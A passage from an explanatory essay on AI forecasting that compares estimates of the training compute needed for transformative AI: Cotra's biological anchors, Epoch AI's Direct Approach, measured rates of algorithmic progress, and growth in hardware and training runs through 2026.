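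She is sceptical of the genome anchor because an ordinary neural network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, while this one would do millions, and nobody knows how to design such a thing. She also has an argument from mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome determined the cost of training, then teaching a mouse-sized model to pick up unfamiliar video games within an hour would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it. (Far larger models have learned a great deal since, but that doesn't answer an argument about cheap training runs.)

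### Brain-sized networks and the horizon

Cotra gives three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%. In all three, she assumes that a transformative model will look like a scaled-up version of the networks of 2020 and will do about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. The anchors differ only in their horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

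Cotra measures that experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time the model needs to process what a person processes in a second, such as three or four words of text. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right. One that handles customer service calls might have to wait until the end of the call, and one that runs a company might have to wait for years. Her formula is:

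**training compute = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of trials grows with model size, and she estimates them at about 1,700 and 0.8.

In the long-horizon anchor, F is 1e16 FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. A network uses between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter, depending on its type and how fast it has to react. Cotra divides F by about 30 to get 3e14 parameters. Raising that to the power 0.8 gives 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 trials, or about two for each parameter. If each trial lasts a subjective year (3.2e7 seconds), the model needs 2e22 seconds of experience, or 650 trillion years. At 1e16 FLOP per second, the total is 2e38 FLOP.

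Cotra's median for this anchor is 1e38 FLOP. Her medians differ somewhat from this kind of calculation because she combines whole probability distributions instead of single values. The gap is larger for the short horizon. A middle value of 32 seconds gives 2e32 FLOP, while her text gives 1e31 and Epoch AI's summary gives 1e32.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
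| Short-horizon network | Trials of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Trials of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | No figure | 10% |

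The last row covers the possibility that even a rerun of evolution's computation would fail with the methods of 2020. Cotra thinks 25% would also be defensible there, but can't see how anyone would get to 50%. She thinks few experts have seriously considered what a training run might achieve if it were almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford in 2020.

Horizon length is her biggest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for a factor of ten million between the short and long anchors. Her case for long horizons starts from the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are far less efficient than that and weren't improving quickly, so developers would have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution did this for animals, and it took about a generation to test whether one animal learned better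 than another. A training run might need trials of similar length.

There are several ways around this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do with homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, and whatever is left to learn over years may be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

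Nobody knows how these effects average out over a real training run. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. Cotra could only guess the share. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while 20% gives 4.4 years, which is about five orders of magnitude longer.

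Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers objected to this part of her analysis more than to any other. He thinks it errs towards overestimating the compute needed, because a model that can read half an essay and write a good next sentence can produce the whole essay by repeating that step, without training on complete essays. But he also says the whole method could be too optimistic. Someone has to arrange for the model to have all those tries at the task that matters, and for scientific research that may be prohibitively difficult, however much compute is available.

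### How long can a model pass for a person?

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute without using the brain as a reference. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they argue that Cotra's model has so many free variables that its answers cover more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that it makes no intermediate predictions anyone could check. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from how well language models predict text and estimates how good the prediction must be before an expert can't tell the model's writing from a person's.

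It uses a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way as the model grows and trains on more data:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to training runs (this α is unrelated to Cotra's). E is the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

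The rest of the loss, above E, has a useful interpretation. It is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to work out whether a model or a person wrote the text. The judge starts with even odds and keeps reading until the evidence is strong enough. Human judges miss most of the clues, so the formula includes a slowdown factor for how much more text they need:

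**tokens needed to tell ≈ slowdown × evidence required ÷ (loss − E)**

A judge needs about 1.8 nats of evidence to be 90% confident that a model, not a person, wrote a text. Nats are the natural-logarithm unit in which researchers usually measure loss. Hoffmann's own model, Chinchilla, had a loss about 0.25 nats per token above E, the estimated minimum. An ideal judge would therefore recognise its writing after about seven tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 350.

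Barnett and Besiroglu then guess how many tokens a model would have to write undetected to be transformative. Their range is about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens, from the length of a scientific paper to that of a book. Their range for the slowdown is about 10 to 290. With the middle of each range (21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53) and Hoffmann's published constants, the formulas give about 1e35 FLOP, a little above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

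That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result is extremely sensitive to both guesses. Under this scaling law, training a model to write ten times as much text without being detected takes about three million times as much compute. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 1e28 to 1e42 FLOP, which is hardly narrower than Cotra's. The distribution also gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used by 2023 without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjust for this, as Cotra did.

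The value of E is another weak point. At 1e35 FLOP the predicted loss is only about 0.3% above E, so a small error in E would change the answer completely. Hoffmann's team fitted E to one kind of model and one dataset, and Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law may not hold for others, let alone with eleven orders of magnitude more compute. One advantage of the method over Cotra's is that researchers could measure the slowdown by asking people to tell a model's writing from human writing.

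Even with perfect inputs, the result would be an upper limit. Sempere (2023) points out in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that writing code nobody can distinguish from an expert programmer's is sufficient to show that an AI can program, but not necessary. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Imitating a person perfectly means reproducing their habits and mistakes as well as their skill, so a developer who only wants the skill should need less compute. Barnett and Besiroglu call their limit "soft" because it depends on the scaling law and on the assumption that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert is as competent as one. Epoch AI adds that its forecasts from the method are not its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

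*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's later model of AI and the economy, treats the compute requirement as a curve, with some tasks automated long before others, rather than as a single threshold. Investment pays for more compute, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model assumes that only compute and better algorithms improve AI, and that software without a body can replace human labour in every task. With its default settings, it immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls such predictions unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise figures, so GATE is of little help in choosing between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP.

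### Twenty years or several hundred million

All of these estimates except the unadjusted lifetime anchor imply that AI learns far less efficiently than people do. The same puzzling gap appears in Byrnes's two ratios of training to a year's work, which are about 20 for a person and several hundred million for an AI.

Cotra's formula suggests where the larger number, Karnofsky's, could come from. Training and running the model use the same FLOP per subjective second, so that figure cancels out and the ratio is the number of years of experience the model needs. The short-horizon calculation above, with 6.5e14 trials of 32 seconds each, gives about 650 million years.

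Existing language models have much lower ratios. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a human about 3,000 years to read, according to Cotra. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as producing one, so the ratio is roughly 10,000. It reaches hundreds of millions only by extrapolating to a model with 3e14 parameters, which needs far more trials than one with GPT-3's 175 billion, and to trials that last half a minute instead of a fraction of a second. So the puzzle comes mostly from assuming that a brain-sized network needs about two trials for every parameter. A person has about 1e14 synapses and only a billion seconds to grow up, or one second for every 100,000 synapses.

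One explanation, which *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that people stop learning too early. The scaling laws for language models imply that a network as large as the brain would need millions of years of learning to make the best use of its size. Early humans would have died long before that, so there was no selection pressure for learning to last that long. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it is most of the answer. He thinks the brain stores much less than the argument requires, and that its learning method is too different from a language model's for the same scaling laws to apply. People also plateau in many skills, which would be odd if they had barely begun to learn.

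Jacob Cannell, in his exchange with Byrnes, explains the difference as a tradeoff between network size and data. A large network that sees little data can perform as well as a small one that sees a lot. It is easier for a brain to add synapses than years of childhood, so evolution favored a large network. Developers have plenty of text but not much fast memory, so they chose smaller networks and trained them for longer. Cannell estimates that the language areas of the brain use up to 1e22 FLOP while a person grows up. Training GPT-3 took 3e23, at least 30 times as much, but that gap is far smaller than the one between the ratios. If he is right, the enormous difference in experience mostly reflects how brains and developers divide up a similar amount of computation, and is weak evidence of how much computation learning requires in total.

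The factor of 20 may also be too low because it counts only one childhood, and a child starts with a brain that hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped for learning. Counting all of evolution's computation toward a single engineer would give a ratio of about 3e18. That is clearly too much, since evolution did it once for everyone, but leaving it out is fair only if developers can find a good learning method without repeating the search. Byrnes thinks they can. He expects that a small team could work out the innate part of human intelligence by trial and error, and the small size of the genome somewhat supports this.

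If he is right about this and about the gaming card, twenty such cards could train an AGI from scratch in about a year. But the ratio of 20 describes people, and nobody has yet shown a learning method for machines that comes close to it.

### After reinforcement learning

Developers in 2025 and 2026 trained their leading language models by combining several of the shortcuts Cotra listed in 2020. The model first learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. It also learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which is close to Cotra's idea of stringing short steps together.

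Reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon. If a model writes 30,000 tokens before it gets feedback on its answer, that is about 10,000 seconds at human reading speed, well inside Cotra's medium range. But this needn't raise the total to the medium-horizon anchor, because the model has already learned most of what it needs from predicting text. If one trial in 10,000 is this long and the rest last a second, the average horizon is only about two seconds, and reinforcement learning accounts for half of the compute. Even if it accounted for 99%, the total would be only a hundred times what prediction alone uses, while the medium-horizon anchor is more than three thousand times the short-horizon one.

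This makes the short-horizon anchor look better than it did in 2020, provided that reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours is enough, which it may not be. Cotra expected long horizons because she thought a transformative model must be able to learn an unfamiliar job over months, and solving problems whose answers a computer can check doesn't show that a model can do that. Developers can't simply train on such jobs either, because a trial that lasts months produces very little feedback. The long-horizon anchor has lost some of its appeal but is still possible.

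The evidence against the evolution anchor is stronger. Cotra argued that if training were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar, which used less compute than evolution did in one second, should have been only about as capable as the first tiny animals with neurons. Language models make this argument much stronger. By her figures, evolution used 1e25 FLOP per second, and models trained with about that much compute in total write fluent prose and working programs. There is little sign that training has to repeat what evolution did, though it may still run into some obstacle that only vast amounts of compute would overcome.

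Existing models count against the low-end estimate of 1e24 FLOP, Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor. Developers have trained models with more than 1e25 FLOP, and none has made the world economy grow ten times as fast, which is roughly her bar for transformative AI. Those models also used better methods than were available in 2020, so matching them with 2020 methods would have taken even more compute. Her adjusted median of 1e28 FLOP and all higher estimates remain possible. An AGI that matches people at most intellectual work without immediately transforming the economy might need less compute than transformative AI.

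The Direct Approach fits these models less well than it fitted those of 2023. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the problem, whether or not its answer reads like a person's, so a model can become more useful while its answers become easier to tell apart from a person's. The method's estimate can still serve as an upper limit on training compute, but a looser one.

Longer thinking also makes it harder to state a training requirement as one number. A model that reasons at length before answering can do as well on some problems as a larger model that answers straight away, so the training compute it needs depends on how much running compute its users will pay for. Longer thinking also changes the ratio of training to running compute in Byrnes's puzzle. If a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning for every token of finished work, a year's work takes about 100 times as much compute,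 and a ratio of 10,000 falls to 100. That is much closer to the human figure of 20, but only because the work takes more compute. The model still needs just as much experience to learn.

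## How better methods lower the requirement

Cotra's anchors describe training with the methods of 2020, which developers have kept improving. An AGI that at first could be trained only in the largest data centre might be within a small company's reach a few years later. The delay depends on how fast the compute needed for a given result falls. Researchers' estimates of that rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

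Researchers measure how fast methods improve by fixing a level of performance and tracking the least compute anyone needed to reach it. If that was 1e24 FLOP one year and 1e23 the next, methods improved tenfold. Comparing each year's best models wouldn't isolate this improvement, because those models also use more compute each year.

### Image classifiers and language models

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the classifier that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained later classifiers and recorded how much compute each had used by the time it matched that score. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about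 every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation, would have cut costs 11-fold over the same seven years. The most efficient classifier, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass.

The 44-fold saving is a bit arbitrary. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its training data but was within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed for a given quality fell 61-fold in three years.

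A more serious problem is that the measurement can't begin until some system has the ability in question, so it misses any saving that made the ability possible. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. That could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, but nobody ran the experiment, so no dataset includes the saving. They therefore think 44-fold may be a large underestimate.

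*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. It fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as a steadily growing supply of parameters and data. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold reduction each year, much faster than Cotra's assumption of a halving about every two and a half years. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

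The fit wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One of the paper's authors concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this may be a devastating problem. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the estimated growth rate could be too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

Predicting Wikipedia text is also a long way from what people now want from AI, but harder tests don't last. By the time a test is easy enough for older models to score anything on it, the newest ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their statistical model places the difficulty of each test and the capability of each AI model on one scale, so that a model normally scores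 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the capability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires several models of different sizes built in the same way, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, the yearly saving on a logarithmic scale, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

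The estimated yearly saving in compute depends heavily on k. It is fivefold using the first Llama family, fourfold using the second and twentyfold using the third, and the error margins stretch the range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third family but found no good reason to exclude it. If they track the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rises to ninefold.

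### Catching up with an existing model

The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several levels on an index of standard tests, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

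Each line goes through only a handful of models, and some are implausibly steep. Epoch AI mentions one estimate of this kind at 30,000-fold a year and another at about 244 million-fold (5^12). One of MIRI's lines starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and nobody thinks methods improved tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, another model that used a lot of compute, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the finding doesn't come only from a few early models that used more compute than they needed.

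Matching an existing result should be faster than achieving a new one, because the follower knows that the result is possible and often knows roughly how the first developer got there. The follower can also learn from the finished model through distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a large one. This can take far less compute than learning from raw text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

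Some of the apparent saving comes from shifting compute from training to use. Alibaba released the language model Qwen3-30B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model is more capable and took only about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold saving in a year. But it writes so many more tokens before it answers that it costs more to use. Developers of newer models have also had more time to tune them to the tests.

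Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because it requires estimating how much the best model would have improved if nobody had increased the compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. That is about half of the actual rise of 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This kind of progress brings the first AGI closer. The catch-up rate matters more for how soon others can build one afterwards.

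Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that better methods cut the compute needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This counts everything, including the compute used for reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Better data, and methods that need scale

A tenfold improvement in methods each year is hard to reconcile with what developers have visibly changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet at that rate methods would have improved about a million-fold between them.

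One explanation is better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now train on text they have filtered, rewritten or generated.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With up to 1e19 FLOP per model, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the whole period, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped, so moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather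 than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

That is only about half the threefold yearly rate from 2024. Patel and Han expect their figure to be too low for large models, partly because some methods help only at a larger scale and partly because they didn't test synthetic data or text from new sources. But they think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to tolerate worse text. Most of the collections they used are selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from selecting from it again are limited.

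The other explanation is that some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The paper extends this trend to about 1e22 FLOP, the compute that notable models used in 2023, and estimates a 352-fold saving.

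Dividing compute better between parameters and data, as Hoffmann's team recommended in 2022, added another 3.7-fold gain. The other improvements in the count together added only 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold over the same period. For someone training with only 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a decade.

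Measured efficiency can therefore rise every year without any new invention. If developers replace LSTMs with Transformers and then train larger Transformers each year, the measured saving over LSTMs keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, while their saving over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold.

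However, the evidence for such large effects is thin. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the conclusions involve extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't easily explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data is probably a simpler explanation.

### From a data centre to forty gaming cards

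Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI takes 5e26 FLOP to train today. Forty RTX 4090 gaming cards, which would have cost about $64,000 at their launch price, deliver about 4e22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. For those cards to train an AGI in a year, better methods would have to lower the requirement 12,500-fold. The waiting time is:

**years = ln(12,500) ÷ ln(yearly saving)**

With a threefold saving each year, that is 9.43 ÷ 1.10, or 8.6 years. The other estimates give very different answers.

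| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 20.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold | 12.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models on 38 tests | 6-fold | 5.3 |
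| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10-fold | 4.1 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2.3 |

The catch-up rates seem to suit this calculation because it starts from an AGI that already exists. But part of the catch-up rate comes from learning from the larger model, and an AGI's owner may not let others train on its outputs. The waits will also be short only if developers catch up with an AGI as quickly as they caught up with the chatbots of 2023 to 2025.

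Even if the average rate is right, the requirement probably won't fall smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold saving to the Transformer alone, out of a total of 3,360-fold, which leaves less than tenfold for everything else. With progress like that, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance would fall slowly for years, with a sudden drop somewhere in the middle. The wait for the forty cards might be much longer than the table suggests, or one discovery might eliminate most of it.

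The calculation also treats the cards, which have 960 gigabytes of memory in total, as one machine. It assumes 40% utilisation, which is typical for data-centre chips with fast links between them but would be hard for home computers to match. The table covers only training, not the compute needed to run the finished AGI.

### A new method on old chips

Steven Byrnes thinks one discovery could lower the requirement. In 2025 he argued that AGI will come from a more brain-like method that nobody has found yet, because he doubts that language models can keep learning as people do. Language models are useful early on because they imitate what people have written, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. It might therefore look like a toy until shortly before it overtook people, with very little research in between. If Byrnes is right about how much computation the brain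 does, the forty cards could give such a system twenty years of learning in about a year and a half.

Chess gives some idea of how much better software can do with old hardware, because old programs still run on new machines and new programs can run with the computing power of old ones. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. With a much later program, Stockfish 8, a competitor could have won that championship using about 50 times less computation than Fritz. Keeping the 1995 software but using modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by far more than a thousandfold. (Later versions of Stockfish include a trained neural network, which would have made the comparison less clean.)

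So hardware mattered more for playing as well as the champion of 1995, but software mattered more for playing like a program from 2015, because the older software hardly reaches that level on any amount of hardware. Hernandez and Brown had the same problem with Go. Better software seems to give a helpful but modest saving for abilities that old methods could reach. The saving may be too large to estimate sensibly for abilities they couldn't reach, and AGI could be one of those.

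In other fields, software accounts for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment with SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. For mixed-integer programming problems, software improved 50-fold over about twenty years, while hardware improved 20-fold.

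None of these gains is close to 12,500-fold. If a new training method saved 50-fold, the illustrative AGI would still take 1e25 FLOP, or about 9,500 gaming cards for a year. A 352-fold saving, as large as the Transformer's, would lower that to roughly 1,350 cards. These figures don't refute Byrnes, who bases his estimate on the brain rather than on the compute used to train language models, but his method would have to be a much bigger advance than any researchers have measured.

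Running existing abilities on home computers has turned out to be much easier. Models that fit on one top gaming card lag the best models by only 6 to 12 months, because newer models can do more with less memory. At four bits per parameter, the older of the two Qwen models needs 36 gigabytes and the newer, better one needs 15, so only the newer one fits on an RTX 4090. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. It also needs only about 10 gigabytes at four bits, compared with 88 for GPT-3.

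But training these models still takes far more than a few gaming cards. The forty cards would need more than seven years to do the 3e23 FLOP that went into GPT-3 or gpt-oss-20b. The short lag is good evidence that an AGI, once it exists, could soon run on a small machine, but it does little to show that anyone could have made it on one.

The usual reply to arguments like Byrnes's is that progress in AI has come mainly from scale. Over the decades computing power has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers, and new methods have often been ways of using the extra hardware. Patel and Han think most work on model design between 2019 and 2025 was valuable mainly because it made larger models possible. These models kept breaking during training or running out of memory, and researchers found ways to stop that. Without the larger clusters, much of this work would have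 achieved little. The Transformer's advantage was also modest in small experiments, so a researcher with one gaming graphics card might not have recognised how important it was.

Companies also have less reason to look for a completely different method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, thousands of researchers would immediately start looking, and they would probably find one before a small team did. Still, history can't rule out a method that needs little compute, because researchers with ever more hardware could easily have missed one.

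AI systems might find better methods themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that makes them better at research, using existing chips. If such a loop is possible, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly, and hardware would not hold it back. Epoch AI's review finds this plausible but uncertain. Software has progressed faster than earlier studies assumed, which makes it more likely. But the biggest improvements depend on scale, so automated researchers would also need large training runs to find out which ideas work, and this makes it less likely.

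If a method that needs little compute appeared, both the big AI companies and the owner of forty gaming cards could use it. And if its advantage grew with compute, as the Transformer's seems to, the companies would benefit more.

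## How much hardware will be available

Better methods lower the compute an AGI needs, and developers can also supply more of it as chips get faster and more plentiful. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed later that year at about 5e26 FLOP, and in July 2026 it was still the largest publicly known training run.

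A larger training run may well have happened since. There are no good public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, and even the older ones rest on hints. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with anything from 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP by comparing it with other models whose size is also uncertain, and labels the figure speculative. Because companies disclose so little, it could be hard to settle questions like the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asks about a run of 1e27 FLOP before June 2027.

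### Why GPT-5 was a step down

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP on that pattern for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Instead it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier.

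Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decrease by cost: post-training, the training that follows pretraining, had become a cheaper way to improve models. Developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways of teaching models to reason that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs only another $4 million. In the same illustration, the new techniques let a model with $20 million of pretraining match one with $200 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies from test to test.

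OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, training problems and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. GPT-4.5 had already been difficult to train. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several.

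In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

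Post-training could not deliver large gains for little compute for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute catches up in eight months. This seems to have happened. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, reports that reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total. It also reports that Anthropic's Mythos did much better than the trend on a combination of tests, with a much larger pretraining run as the leading explanation. That is indirect evidence for a return to growth. The prediction about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed without a figure for its training compute.

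### From chips to FLOP

The number of chips in a cluster gives a better idea of what developers could do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100s, to train Grok 3. An H100 does about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. With 40% utilisation and 90 days (7.8 million seconds) of training, the rule from the first section gives:

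**100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 3e26 FLOP**

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024. Three doublings bring it to about 800,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026, meaning a mix of chips with the computing power of that many H100s. Running that site for the same 90 days would yield 2.5e27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, five times as much as Grok 4, or 5e27 with 8-bit numbers. Reinforcement learning would yield fewer FLOP, because the model spends much of its time writing answers, and memory bandwidth slows the chips while it does so. If utilisation fell to a third of the usual level, another 90 days at 16 bits would add only about 8e26 FLOP.

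Companies also have more than one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. Even SpaceXAI, with the fewest chips of the five, could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 24 days, so a shortage of chips can't explain why no known training run has been larger than Grok 4's.

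### What has made the runs grow

Most of the growth came from spending. 80,000 Hours breaks annual growth of about 4.2 times into factors of 2.5 from spending, 1.3 from faster chips and 1.3 from adapting chips better to AI. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest cluster tripled each year, while total training compute grew 4.6-fold. Better utilisation contributed little. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by about 10% a year among the few models with data.

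Longer training runs were more important, accounting for about a third of the growth since 2018 by Epoch AI's estimate. But a run that lasts much more than a year finishes with outdated methods, and a competitor who started later could overtake it. If run length accounts for a third of fivefold annual growth on a logarithmic scale, growth without it would be only 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks this limit on run length could slow the trend after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

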